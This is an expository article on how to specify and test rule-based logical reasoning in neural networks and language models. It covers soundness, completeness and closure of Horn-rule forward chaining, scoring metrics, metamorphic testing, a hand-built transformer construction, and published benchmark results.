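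Capping the length of names restores the guarantee that reasoning stops, but it can keep the reasoner from deriving facts that follow from the rules. If the example also included the rule N(s(s(s(0)))) → goal, the facts and rules would entail "goal". That fact contains no numbers, but a reasoner that may not mention any number above 2 would never derive it. A tester can safely limit which facts a reasoner has to report, but limiting the facts it may use along the way changes what it can prove.

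### Premises that contradict each other

Suppose the crafting rules also say that nobody can have both a sheep and a log (A ∧ D → ⊥), and the player has both. No situation satisfies all these premises, so there can be no counterexample, and they entail every statement, including "the player has a diamond". If soundness means deriving only entailed statements, it now excludes nothing, and completeness requires the model to derive that the player has a diamond. A model that asserts everything, which was the standard example of an unsound reasoner, is therefore both sound and complete.

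The step-by-step definition of soundness works better here. Forward chaining treats ⊥ as one more statement and goes from {A, D} to {A, B, D, E, ⊥}. No rule has the diamond as its head, so a model that adds it has still taken an unsound step. Forward chaining is then no longer complete in the classical sense, but that loss is worth accepting, because a test under the classical definition could not distinguish a model that follows the rules from one that adds arbitrary statements.

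This treatment resembles the philosopher Gilbert Harman's advice for people. Someone who discovers a contradiction among their beliefs may not have the time or ability to find the best way out. Harman (1984) argues in *Logic and Reasoning* that it is then sometimes right to live with the contradiction and keep it fairly isolated.

Isolation leaves open whether to trust what follows from the disputed facts. The player's wool depends on the sheep, which may be the false premise. A stricter repair considers every way to restore consistency by withdrawing as few facts as possible, and keeps only what follows in all of them. Removing the sheep leaves the log and the stick, while removing the log leaves the sheep, wool and string. No item remains in both cases, so the player may conclude nothing about any of them, but would keep an unrelated fact, such as having a bucket. If it is clear which premise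 to trust, for example because it is newer, the reasoner can instead add it and remove enough others to restore consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes such an operation, called "revision".

Belardinelli and colleagues avoid the issue by leaving out queries that follow from the rules but contradict the record. That is reasonable for a test of missing facts, but the scores don't show how the models would handle a policy document with conflicting clauses.

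### Rules in ordinary language

The crafting prompt of Xue and colleagues contains the rule "If I have Wool, then I can create String". They stipulate that having an item and being able to create it count as the same statement, but a model might take "have" literally. A player with a sheep and a log can create wool and a stick, but does not yet have wool, so under the literal reading the rule about string does not apply and the right answer is "wool and a stick". The tester's oracle's answer also includes string and a fishing rod, so the tester would record a failure to apply rules, even though the model's inference is correct under the literal meaning of "have".

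Monotonicity would be the wrong requirement if the rules were read as saying that crafting uses up the ingredients. A correct inventory would then have to drop wool when the player turns it into string. The rules of Xue and colleagues describe what a player can obtain, so nothing has to be removed.

The word "normally" is similarly ambiguous. Kraus and colleagues distinguish "if α, normally β" from "normally, if α then β". Let α be "it is a penguin" and β "it flies". Under the first reading, the rule is about penguins, and a reasoner given a penguin should conclude that it flies. Under the second, the rule is true simply because most things are not penguins, and it may imply nothing about the exceptional case of a penguin.

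A test can avoid such disputes by stating in the prompt how to read its rules, as ClosureBench does with its list of rule semantics. It can also accept every answer that is correct under some reasonable reading, which is fairer to the model but makes the test easier to pass. Asking the model to write down its reading before drawing conclusions would let a grader score interpretation and inference separately. If a test does none of these, its accuracy figure mixes interpretation with inference in unknown proportions.

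### Should a reasoner derive everything?

Even when the meaning of the rules is settled, it isn't obvious that a good reasoner would derive all their consequences, and Harman argues that it would not. He separates implication, which is a relation between statements, from reasoning, which changes one's beliefs and can remove them as well as add them. A and A → B always imply B, but someone who believes A and A → B should not always come to believe B. B may be absurd, in which case it is better to give up A or A → B. Or B may be acceptable but not worth having, because the mind is finite, and filling it with as many consequences as possible would waste time and leave no room for anything else.

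Harman's *Change in View* (1986) develops this approach at book length. The principle of clutter avoidance has become a standard objection to the idea that logic prescribes what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* illustrates it with someone who believes that they are wearing blue socks. This belief entails that they are wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, along with infinitely many other statements of no interest.

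How far Harman's objection counts against maximality depends on the reasoner. The clutter in the socks example comes from "or", which can attach any statement to any other. Horn rules over a fixed list of statements don't produce such combinations. A next-state predictor for the crafting example writes six digits at every step, so the closure, 111111, is as long as the starting facts, 100100. The objection has almost no force for this network, but it has a great deal for a language model that writes its conclusions out in words, since every useless sentence takes time and makes the answer harder to read.

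The point about absurd conclusions also applies only partly to models. A person who reaches an absurd conclusion can give up a premise, but a model asked what follows from a prompt in which cats are birds would be answering a different question if it gave up that rule. But if users ask for advice and their own rules lead to an absurd conclusion, they would probably rather be told so than be given the conclusion.

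Harman also objects that a conclusion can be less likely than any of its premises, so someone who keeps accepting consequences may end up believing something quite improbable. The philosopher Hartry Field deals with this by using a bound, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If n premises entail a conclusion, confidence in the conclusion should be at least the sum of the confidences in the premises, minus n − 1. The fishing rod depends on two facts and four recipes. With 95% confidence in each of the six, the bound is 5.7 − 5, or 70%. With twenty premises at the same confidence, it is zero. Requiring a reasoner to accept every consequence therefore makes sense when the premises are stipulated, as in a game or a test, but much less sense when they are a long list of probable claims.

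Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, runs into the same difficulty from the other side. Its standard models represent what an agent knows as whatever is true in all the situations the agent cannot rule out. If A and A → B are true in all of them, so is B. The agent therefore automatically knows every consequence of what it knows, including theorems that nobody will ever prove. This is the problem of logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* traces it to a principle that anyone who uses these models has to accept:

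K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)

Kφ means that the agent knows φ, so the formula means that if the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then it also knows ψ.

One response is to change what the models describe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on belief revision, Isaac Levi holds that people are committed to all the consequences of their beliefs but usually fail to live up to the commitment. Harman's distinction between explicit and implicit beliefs is similar. People believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002 without having thought about it, because their explicit beliefs obviously imply it. Implicit beliefs cause no clutter, however many there are. In the same sense, a reasoner could implicitly hold the whole infinite list of numbers from the successor rule if it correctly answered any question about one of them.

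Another response is to require an agent to believe a consequence only when it knows that it is a consequence. This avoids making impossible demands of people, such as believing a theorem whose shortest proof has more steps than the visible universe has protons. It is far too lenient a standard for testing models, because a model that recognised no implications would satisfy it.

Restricting completeness by topic is more useful. A reasoner is complete relative to a set of questions Q if it derives every entailed statement in Q, which can be a single query or everything expressible in a fixed vocabulary. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four approaches to the omniscience problem, two of which come close to these options. In awareness models, an agent knows only the consequences it is aware of, which in one common version are those that use only concepts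 it has. In algorithmic knowledge, an agent knows the answers that its own procedure returns when queried. The paper shows that the four approaches are equally expressive in some settings but differ in expressiveness in others, especially when probability is involved.

Harman considers a related suggestion, that someone who has reason to take a position on C, and sees that their beliefs imply C, has reason to believe C. He worries that this begs the question by assuming that noticing an implication can move anyone to a conclusion. This is a serious problem for a theory of why logic matters to human reasoning, but not for a specification, which only has to define which conclusions a model should reach, not what makes it reach them.

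For Horn rules, a restriction to one question works neatly, and it rescues maximality as well. Suppose the question is whether the player can make string. Working backwards from C leaves only B → C and A → B. Forward chaining with these two rules produces

{A, D} → {A, B, D} → {A, B, C, D}

The run still makes string at the second step, as it did with all four recipes, because working backwards keeps every rule that could contribute to string. The run is not maximal for the full list, since it never makes the stick, but it is monotone, maximal and sound for the relevant rules. The theorem that only one run has all three properties therefore still applies.

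The shortcut of considering only the relevant rules is less safe for richer rules. If birds fly unless they are penguins, the rules relevant to "flies" must include those that could establish "penguin", or the reasoner will miss the fact that should block the conclusion. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so every rule that contributes to the contradiction is relevant to every question.

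## How is a model tested against them?

Most tests compare a model with a program that does forward chaining. The tester

1. generates facts and rules,
2. runs the program, which serves as the oracle, to get the correct states,
3. gives the same facts and rules to the model,
4. reads the model's output as a set of facts, or as a sequence of such sets,
5. compares the two results.

Every step involves choices, and the same model can look nearly perfect or rather poor depending on how the tester makes them.

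### Problems that need several steps

Random rules make poor tests because they rarely chain. Suppose four statements in a vocabulary of 64 hold, and each rule requires two randomly chosen statements to hold. A given rule then applies about 0.3% of the time, and with 32 such rules the chance that at least one applies is only about 9%. When none applies, a model that just repeats its input is right.

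Xue and colleagues therefore build chains into the problems for their small next-state predictors. Each problem has 32 rules, and six of them always form the same pattern:

p → q, p → r, p → s, q ∧ r → t, r ∧ s → u, t ∧ u → v

The only starting fact is p, so the correct run adds q, r and s, then t and u, then v. The other 26 rules are random, except that each also requires a statement w, which the correct run never adds. These rules test whether a model wrongly applies a rule when only part of its body holds. But every correct run has the same shape, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle longer chains or other patterns.

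The crafting prompts use real Minecraft recipes. Each prompt combines several groups of recipes, each made by picking an item at random and tracing back what it requires. The player's starting items are also chosen at random, so some items may be impossible to make. If every item could be made, a model could get full marks by listing everything the recipes mention.

### Scoring the final answer

Let N be the set of facts that the model adds to the starting facts, and K the set that forward chaining adds. Two fractions describe the errors:

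precision = |N ∩ K| / |N|

recall = |N ∩ K| / |K|

The bars denote the size of a set, and N ∩ K is the set of facts in both N and K. Precision is the share of the model's new facts that follow from the rules, so it measures soundness in the looser sense, which requires only that the rules entail each fact. Recall is the share of the facts to be derived that the model found, so it measures completeness. Exact match is 1 if the answer is exactly the closure and 0 otherwise.

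We can add a seventh statement to the crafting example, G for a diamond, which no recipe produces. The player starts with A and D, and the model's final answer is {A, B, C, D, E, G}. The model added B, C, E and G, but G doesn't follow from the recipes, so precision is 3/4. Forward chaining adds B, C, E and F, and the model missed F, so recall is also 3/4. Exact match is 0 because the two sets differ.

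Including the starting facts would raise both fractions to 5/6, although copying the input takes no reasoning. Accuracy per statement can make the model look even better. The model is wrong about two statements, F and G, so its accuracy is 71% with seven statements but 97% with 64. With 64 statements, a model that only repeats its input would get 94%.

The same two degenerate models as before show why a tester needs more than one score:

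| Final answer, with seven statements | Precision | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B, C, D, E, G} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| {A, D}, repeating the input | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B, C, D, E, F, G}, asserting everything | 4/5 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B, C, D, E, F}, the closure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model that asserts everything has higher precision than the one that found three of the four items, because only one statement in the vocabulary does not follow. If the vocabulary had 64 statements, the precision of the model that asserts everything would fall to 4/62, or 6%, so precision is hard to compare between tests with different vocabularies. The model that repeats its input adds no facts, so its precision is undefined. A tester can reasonably count this as perfect soundness, but should then report recall as well. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, combines the two in one number but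 does not show which kind of error the model makes.

### Scoring the steps

Maximality and monotonicity concern steps, so measuring them requires the whole run. Suppose the model reached its answer like this:

{A, D} → {A, B, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E, G}

The monotonicity score is the share of facts that each state passes on to the next, here 11 out of 11. The maximality score is the share of applicable rules whose head is in the next state. Two rules apply at the first step, three at the second and four at the third. Only C ∧ E → F fails to produce its head, so the score is 8/9. This score is generous because A → B counts three times, although B was missing from the state only once. Counting only the rules whose head is not yet in the state gives 3/4. The stepwise soundness score is the share of new facts that are heads of rules that applied, which is also 3/4.

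These scores suit a network that outputs whole states. A language model writes one conclusion after another, and it isn't clear where one state ends and the next begins. Xue and colleagues therefore check only whether a fact is missing from the finished text. They argue that such incompleteness implies a failure of maximality and is simpler to check. The implication holds only if the model has kept all its facts and taken enough steps. If the fishing rod is missing, the model may have skipped the recipe for it, but it may also have lost track of the string or stopped too early.

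### Correct earlier states or the model's own

A tester can give the model the correct state before every step, or let it continue from its own output. Xue and colleagues do the latter. For each of the first three steps, they report how often all the statements in the state are correct.

For a deterministic model, the two protocols give the same number of entirely correct runs. If the model gets every step right when given the correct states, its own first state is correct, so its second input is too, and so on to the end. If it gets some step wrong, its own run also first goes wrong at the earliest such step, and the protocols differ only after that.

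What happens then depends on the kind of error. Suppose the player has a sheep and a log, and the model forgets to make the stick at the first step:

{A, D} → {A, B, D} → {A, B, C, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E, F}

The recipe for the stick still applies at the second step, so the model applies it then, and its last two states match the oracle's. In the earlier run where the model invented a log for the player with only a sheep, none of the three later states matches the oracle's. Yet each run contains only one wrong step if the tester judges every step against the state just before it. The model tends to recover after applying a rule late, but an invented fact tends to lead to more false facts. A forgotten fact comes back if a rule can derive it again, but a forgotten starting fact is usually lost permanently.

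A model that runs on its own output also meets inputs unlike those it saw in training. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a network to write one conclusion that follows from a single rule application, or "None" if nothing is left to derive. The training examples contained only correct earlier conclusions. At test time, the network's own conclusions went back into its input until it wrote "None". Tafjord and colleagues note that errors accumulate in this loop, but that single steps were reliable enough to limit this. Since the loop adds one fact at a time, a fair test would score it on completeness, not maximality.

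### How small errors add up

Exact match is harder to achieve as the output grows. Assuming independent errors, a model that gets each statement right 99.9% of the time gets all 64 statements of a state right about 94% of the time (0.999⁶⁴), and completes ten such steps without an error only 53% of the time. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes ten steps without an error about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). To get 99% of ten-step runs right, with 64 statements per step, a model could get only about one statement in 64,000 wrong.

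Errors at different steps are rarely independent, but the error rate at each step still limits how many runs can contain an error. If each of ten steps is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of runs contain an error, when no two errors fall in the same run. At least 1% do, when all ten steps go wrong in the same runs. So between 90% and 99% of runs are correct, and independent errors would give a figure close to 90%.

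Belardinelli and colleagues' results on ClosureBench show such bunching. DeepSeek V4 Pro got about 61 of the 960 questions wrong per run, but these errors fell in only 43 of the three-question scenarios, all among the 192 where the convention matters. If errors had occurred independently at the same rate, about 55 scenarios would have had at least one. A tester who wants to know how often whole answers are right should therefore count them directly rather than calculate the figure from the average accuracy per question.

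### One question at a time or a full list

A yes-or-no question tests a single statement, so a set of questions samples the closure and what lies outside it, and a model's score depends on which statements are chosen. For each theory, Clark and colleagues take one true statement at every depth (the number of chained rule applications needed to derive it) and add its negation as a false one. They add an equal number of questions about facts that don't follow, and draw half of those facts from the heads of rules that did not apply, which makes them harder to reject than statements that no rule mentions. Half of all the answers are "true", so guessing gets 50%.

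Negated questions expose a shortcut that would score well on a simpler test. A program that only looks up the given facts and treats everything else as false will wrongly reject a conclusion that takes four steps and wrongly accept its negation, so it does worse than guessing on such questions. A network that Clark and colleagues trained only on lookup questions got 100% at depth zero, about 10% at depth four, and 54% over the whole test set. Accuracy should therefore be broken down by depth.

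Even on a balanced set of questions, a model can score well without getting the whole closure right. Suppose the model again answers {A, B, C, D, E, G}, now in a vocabulary of 64 statements, and half the questions concern the four facts to be derived while half concern the 58 statements that do not follow. The model is right on 75% of the first half and 98% of the second, so its accuracy is 87%, although its exact match is 0. The balanced sample also obscures the model's precision. The model wrongly accepts only 2% of the unsupported statements, but that amounts to one false new fact for every three true ones.

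In full enumeration, the model must list every conclusion that follows from a theory. Tafjord and colleagues tested this on theories with about ten conclusions each. A network that wrote all the conclusions in one go, after training on theories with shallower questions, reached an F1 of 94.5% but got the whole set exactly right for only 44.6% of the theories. A network of the same type, trained to the same depth to answer single questions, answered 96.6% of them correctly. A network that derived one conclusion at a time reached an F1 of 99.5%, only five points higher than the all-at-once network, but got the whole set exactly right for 93.9% of the theories.

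A similar gap appears with a richer rule language. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, tested 14 language models on answer set programming, which allows negation and "or" and in which one program can have several acceptable sets of conclusions, called answer sets. The models had to

- decide whether a single fact is true, false or unknown,
- check whether a proposed set is an answer set,
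- compute an answer set themselves.

The models did relatively well at deciding and checking but struggled to compute. Part of this gap comes from the format, since random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no checks right but almost never produces a correct answer set. Ren and colleagues also used different programs for different tasks. Those for questions about single facts had exactly one answer set and no "or", while those for checking and computing could have several answer sets. Comparing computing with checking therefore gives better evidence than comparing it with answering questions about single facts.

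### Reading the output

Text has to be interpreted before it can be tested, unlike the output of a network that produces zeros and ones. Xue and colleagues search the model's responses to their crafting prompts for phrases such as "so I can create Stone Stairs". This works because they fine-tuned the model to write in that form. If another model wrote "that gives me stone stairs", the search would miss it and record an omission. The search also ignores the reason the model gives. "I have Log, and so I can create String" would count as deriving string, although a log yields only a stick.

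Parsing mistakes can outnumber the errors a tester wants to measure. If a parser misses 2% of the facts a model states, a perfect reasoner's measured recall drops to 98%. If each answer contains ten facts and the misses are independent, its exact-match score drops to about 82%. Before trusting the scores, a tester can have people read a sample of outputs and compare their readings with the parser's.

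Requiring a fixed format makes replies easier to parse, but evaluators must decide how to score replies that break it. Belardinelli and colleagues ask for a single JSON object, a standard machine-readable format, and count an unreadable reply as wrong. If a model gives 81 correct answers, 9 wrong ones and 10 unreadable ones, its accuracy is 81% when unreadable replies count as wrong and 90% when they are left out. The 81% figure suits someone who wants to deploy the model as it is, while the 90% figure comes closer to measuring its reasoning. However, leaving out unreadable replies can mislead if long, difficult problems cause most of them, because the remaining test is easier.

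Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) test longer reasoning in free text by converting it into a graph. They use 21 kinds of logic puzzle, including Sudoku-like grids. Each node of the graph is one claim, such as "the cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9", and each edge links a premise to a conclusion or a claim to its restatement. A program checks the claims against the puzzle. A language model assigns the edges under rules specific to each puzzle, and the researchers inspected a sample by hand.

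This division of labour matches the two notions of soundness. A program can establish that a claim is true of the puzzle, but a true claim may still be a guess. The stricter, stepwise check tests whether earlier claims support it, and so relies on the edges, the less reliable part of the method. The graph also marks tentative claims separately. If a model writes "suppose this cell is 9" and then rejects the idea, a search for phrases would wrongly count the 9 as an assertion.

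One of their scores is the depth of the earliest incorrect claim, which shows where the reasoning first went wrong. Their graphs also show differences in reasoning that a correct final answer doesn't reveal. Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle twice, once by a fairly direct deduction and once after scattered exploration, and a test of final answers would give both attempts the same score.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

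Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so one reply is only a sample of the model's possible replies. Belardinelli and colleagues point out that even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely word, hosted models can give different replies because of how servers group requests and carry out the arithmetic. Their own repeated runs, however, differed only slightly.

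Two models can have the same average score over several runs but differ in consistency. If one always answers the same half of the questions correctly, and the other has an even chance on every question in each run, both average 50%. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly in all three runs, the first model still scores 50% but the second scores 12.5%. Anyone who will use a model repeatedly on the same rules needs to know how consistent it is. Taking a majority vote over several replies can hide inconsistency, and the score then applies to the model with voting, not to a single reply.

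### Tests that need no oracle

An oracle requires formal rules and a program that handles them correctly, but some tests require less. Property-based testing, a common method in software engineering, generates many random inputs and looks for one whose output breaks a stated property. It works well with the step-by-step definitions because checking them doesn't require a list of correct answers. When a step fails, the tester can delete rules and facts one at a time for as long as the failure persists, leaving a small example of the error.

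Metamorphic testing does not even require the tester to know what follows from the rules. It changes an input in a way that should have a known effect and compares the model's two outputs. For a reasoner that lists everything that follows from Horn rules, useful changes include:

| Change to the input | Required effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|
| Reorder the rules or the facts | None |
| Rename every statement consistently | The same conclusions under the new names |
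| Add a fact that no rule mentions | That fact appears and nothing else changes |
| Add any other fact | No conclusion disappears |
| Remove a rule | No new conclusion appears |
| Add one of the correct conclusions as a fact | None |

The last change amounts to telling the player with a sheep and a log that they also have wool. The closure stays the same, because the player could make wool anyway. If the model then no longer finds the fishing rod, the tester can tell that at least one of its two answers is wrong without knowing which.

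*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) lists many such relations for ordinary text, such as adding an irrelevant sentence or joining two premises that each imply the same conclusion. The right relation depends on the task. For example, one listed relation is that negating a statement should reverse the verdict. This works when the only answers are "true" and "false", but the negation of an unknown statement is still unknown.

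Changing the wording can also change the logic by accident. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing "car" with "vehicle" in the premise "My car has four wheels". The conclusion "I own a car" then no longer follows, so a model that changes its answer is right. To avoid this, *LGMT* rewrites the logical formula behind a sentence into an equivalent one and translates only the changed part back into English. For instance, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Even this rewrite is safe only under classical logic. A reasoner that applies rules only forwards, as the oracle of ClosureBench does, can conclude "Tweety can fly" from "Tweety is a bird" using the first rule but not the second.

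In a second paper, *LGMT*, Zhou, Fang and Zheng (2026) tested six language models on 3,091 pairs of equivalent problems. The models gave conflicting answers on 21% to 29% of the pairs. Renaming symbols caused conflicts in 33% of cases, and restructuring the premises in 16%. Counting conflicts requires no reference answers, which is useful because most of the pairs come from FOLIO, the dataset whose reference answers did not always agree with a symbolic solver.

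A conflict proves an error only if the two problems are equivalent and the tester has read both replies correctly. If the translator turned a double negation into a single one, the model would be right to change its answer. Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of reported conflicts and found few false alarms. Randomness can also cause conflicts. A model that answers "true" to a prompt 90% of the time and "false" otherwise will contradict itself in 18% of pairs of identical prompts. Testers can measure this baseline by running the unchanged prompt twice.

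A model can pass these tests and still be wrong. The model that asserts everything passes every test in the table above. The model that repeats its input fails only the last one, because its answer grows when it receives wool as an extra fact. Zhou and colleagues define a rate for pairs on which the two answers agree but are wrong. Their published accuracy and conflict figures imply that this happened on roughly 14% to 22% of the pairs, depending on the model, if the reference answers are right. Metamorphic tests are therefore good at finding errors but cannot replace scores for soundness and completeness.

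The same methods can test the oracle itself. Datalog engines do forward chaining on a large scale, and they contain bugs. A tool called queryFuzz finds some of these by using the fact that Datalog programs without negation are monotone. *Finding Cross-rule Optimization Bugs in Datalog Engines* (2024) presents a different check, which evaluates the rules one at a time so that the engine cannot optimise across them, and compares the result with that of a normal run. Of nine bugs that this check found in the engine Soufflé, eight were older than the first bug report from DLSmith, an earlier testing tool that apparently missed them. For small test problems, a tester may be safer with a short forward-chaining loop than with an optimised engine.

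## Can neural networks meet the requirements, and do trained ones?

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can meet all three requirements exactly. Xue and colleagues prove this by choosing the weights by hand for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The same weights work for all rules and starting facts over a list of n statements, up to a maximum input length. Training may not find such weights, though. Trained networks range from nearly perfect on narrow synthetic problems to poor when they have to write out a complete set of conclusions.

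### A transformer with hand-picked weights

A transformer works on a list of rows of numbers. In each layer, attention gives every row a weighted average of information from all the rows, and a small feedforward network then transforms each row on its own. Both parts add their results to the row's existing contents.

Xue and colleagues use rows of 2n numbers, half for a rule's body and half for its head. The current state gets a row too, with zeros in the body half. This treats the state as a rule with an empty body, which always applies. At the start of the crafting example, the input is:

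| Row | Body half | Head half |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | 100000 | 010000 |
| B → C | 010000 | 001000 |
| D → E | 000100 | 000010 |
| C ∧ E → F | 001010 | 000001 |
| Current state | 000000 | 100100 |

The network computes the next state in the last row. It begins by testing which rules apply, using the product

score = (s − 1) · α

Here s is the state, 1 is a row of n ones, α is the rule's body, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Subtracting 1 turns every statement in the state into 0 and every missing one into −1, so the score is minus the number of body statements that the state lacks. For example, if the state is (1,0,1), then s − 1 is (0,−1,0). A rule with body (1,0,0) scores 0 and therefore applies, while one with body (0,1,0) scores −1 and does not. In the crafting example, the five rows score 0, −1, 0, −2 and 0.

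Attention then turns the scores into weights by multiplying each score by a large constant λ, raising e to the result, and dividing by the total so that the weights add up to 1. Before the division, a score of 0 becomes e⁰ = 1, while a score of −1 becomes e^(−λ), about 0.00005 when λ is 10. The three rows that apply therefore each get almost exactly a third of the weight. One attention head is enough for any number of applicable rules, because they all score 0 and share the weight equally. The average of the head halves is about 1/3 for A, B, D and E, and almost 0 for C and F.

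The network multiplies this average by another constant, μ, and adds the old state. With μ = 3, the result is roughly (2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0). The sum acts as a logical "or". A statement's value may exceed 1, but it is close to 0 only if the statement was not in the old state and no applicable rule derives it.

The feedforward part rounds each number x to 0 or 1:

3 · max(0, x − 1/3) − 3 · max(0, x − 2/3)

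This is 0 for x up to 1/3, 1 for x from 2/3 upwards, and linear in between. Four hidden units per number are enough, two for the formula and two to cancel the old x, which the layer would otherwise add back. In the example, the output is 110110, or {A, B, D, E}, as forward chaining requires. The network appends this state as a new row and runs again. The earlier states remain in the input and always apply, but they don't change the result, since they contain nothing that the current state lacks.

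### The limit on input length

The averaging step also causes the length limit. If all N rows apply and only one derives a certain new statement, that statement gets 1/N of the weight, so μ must be at least 2N/3 for the result to reach 2/3. But a large μ also magnifies the tiny weights on rules that do not apply, so λ must be large enough to keep those weights small. The theorem of Xue and colleagues therefore fixes a maximum length before choosing the weights, and covers every run in which the number of rules plus the number of steps stays below it.

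If the maximum is 100 rows, μ = 67 and λ = 10 are just sufficient. If the same network gets 300 rows that all apply, a statement that only one of them derives has the value 67/300, or 0.22, which rounds to 0. The network has failed to apply a rule, so the step is not maximal. Soundness can also fail. If 299 rules share a head and each lacks one statement from its body, their tiny weights add up to about 0.9 for that head, and the network asserts it without support. This construction can therefore be correct on short lists of rules and fail on long ones, although both inputs are contrived and a different construction might avoid the limit.

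The construction also runs the layer once for every step of forward chaining, and some such repetition seems unavoidable. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) cites earlier results that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve all Horn problems in a single pass. Roughly, each layer does a limited amount of work on the previous layer's output, while a chain of rules can be any length. Writing out intermediate states avoids this limit because each new state adds another pass through the network.

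### Small networks trained on one pattern

Xue and colleagues also trained networks of this size from examples. They reduced the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to one layer and one head. They removed the signals that mark the order of the rows, as in their theory, but kept a normalisation step that the theory leaves out. Training each network on about 4.2 million problems took around an hour on one graphics card.

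Each problem had 32 rules and ran for three steps, and a state counted as correct only if all n bits were right. In these 2025 results, networks with rows of 2n numbers or more reached consistently high accuracy even at the third step, while accuracy began to fall in narrower ones. This fits the width in the theorem. Xue and colleagues say it shows that the theorem is tight, which seems too strong, because a narrower network may have suitable weights that training does not find.

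The test was also very narrow, because every problem used the same pattern of six rules and a single starting fact. No rule that applied had more than two statements in its body, and no two applicable rules had the same head. The crafting example would fall outside this family because it starts from two facts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can find weights that follow this pattern under arbitrary names, but much weaker evidence about forward chaining in general. Xue and colleagues note that they have not established whether the networks learned a correct strategy.

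Their experiments with crafting recipes, published in 2025, came closer to ordinary language. They fine-tuned the full GPT-2 (12 layers with 12 heads each) on 65,536 prompts and tested it on another 16,384, doing this separately for recipe chains of up to one, three and five steps. Each model had to write one sentence for every item it derived and finish by stating that it could create nothing else, so stopping too early would leave items out. All three models scored above 85%. An error rate of up to 15% is high for prompts built like the training ones, although GPT-2 was already an old and small model by then.

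### Soft reasoners

Networks had scored high on rules written in English some years earlier. In 2020, Clark and colleagues reported the following accuracies, in percent, for RoBERTa on true-or-false questions. Each column is a separate network, and its heading gives the greatest number of chained rule applications in that network's training questions.

| Depth of test question | Trained to 1 | Trained to 2 | Trained to 3 | Trained to 5 |
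|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The network with training questions up to depth three did almost as well at depths four and five, which is the result that made the paper well known. The network trained to depth two did not extend in this way. A system that had learned to apply one rule and repeat would have no reason to fail at depth four after succeeding at depth two, so at least the shallower networks had learned something more limited. (Later researchers found that such networks can also fail on problems from a new distribution even when the depth is familiar.)

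The skill depended partly on the wording of the training data. The best network trained only on template sentences scored 66% on rules that crowdworkers had paraphrased into more natural English, and training on the paraphrases raised this to 98%. Networks other than RoBERTa also learned the skill. BERT, a similar language model, reached 95%, and ESIM, an older kind of network, reached 80%.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether a network could identify the facts an answer depends on. Its F1 was 94%, and it identified exactly the right facts for just over 70% of the questions. This result is relevant to strict, stepwise soundness, but a network can name the right facts when asked without having used them to reach its answer.

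### Direct answers and written derivations

Vompa and Tammet (2026) returned to plain Horn rules, with no English. They trained transformers with eight or more layers on problems with up to 30 statements and chains of up to six steps. The networks learned to determine whether a statement is provable, both directly and by writing out a derivation first. These derivations apply one rule at a time, taking the first usable one from left to right, so even a perfect derivation is generally not maximal.

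Learning both tasks together raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 19 percentage points on average, on problems structured differently from the training ones but with the same limits on size and chain length. The benefit depended on having at least as many layers as the chain had steps. When Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128, direct answers became as accurate as written derivations on chains no longer than those in the training data. On longer chains, writing out the steps remained better, as one would expect if each layer can do only a limited part of the work.

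They also tried a network closer to the construction of Xue and colleagues, in which the same layer runs eight times. When both networks had feedforward parts, this design improved direct answers over eight separate layers by about seven points on one kind of unfamiliar problem, but by less than two on another. Reusing a layer may therefore help a network learn a general next-step operation, but the gain was modest.

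### Judging an answer and producing one

General language models get no such tailored training, and many problems people would give them contain exceptions and alternatives. The 2025 study of answer set programming by Ren and colleagues covered such problems, with 1,000 examples for each of three tasks. The table gives percentage scores for seven of the 14 models and the average for all 14. The scores for deciding about one fact and for checking a proposed set are F1 scores, averaged over the possible answers. A computed set counts as right only if the whole set matches one of the correct ones.

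| Model (tested in 2025) | Decide one fact | Check a set | Compute a set, formal notation | Compute a set, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 51.9 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 25.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 85.0 | 69.2 | 29.0 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 96.7 | 79.4 | 24.4 | 23.4 |
| o3-mini | 98.2 | 85.9 | 60.0 | 53.1 |
| o4-mini | 97.2 | 80.0 | 64.5 | 60.4 |
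| DeepSeek R1 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 81.7 | 29.7 |
| Average of 14 models | 67.2 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 22.4 |

(The first two columns are for formal notation.)

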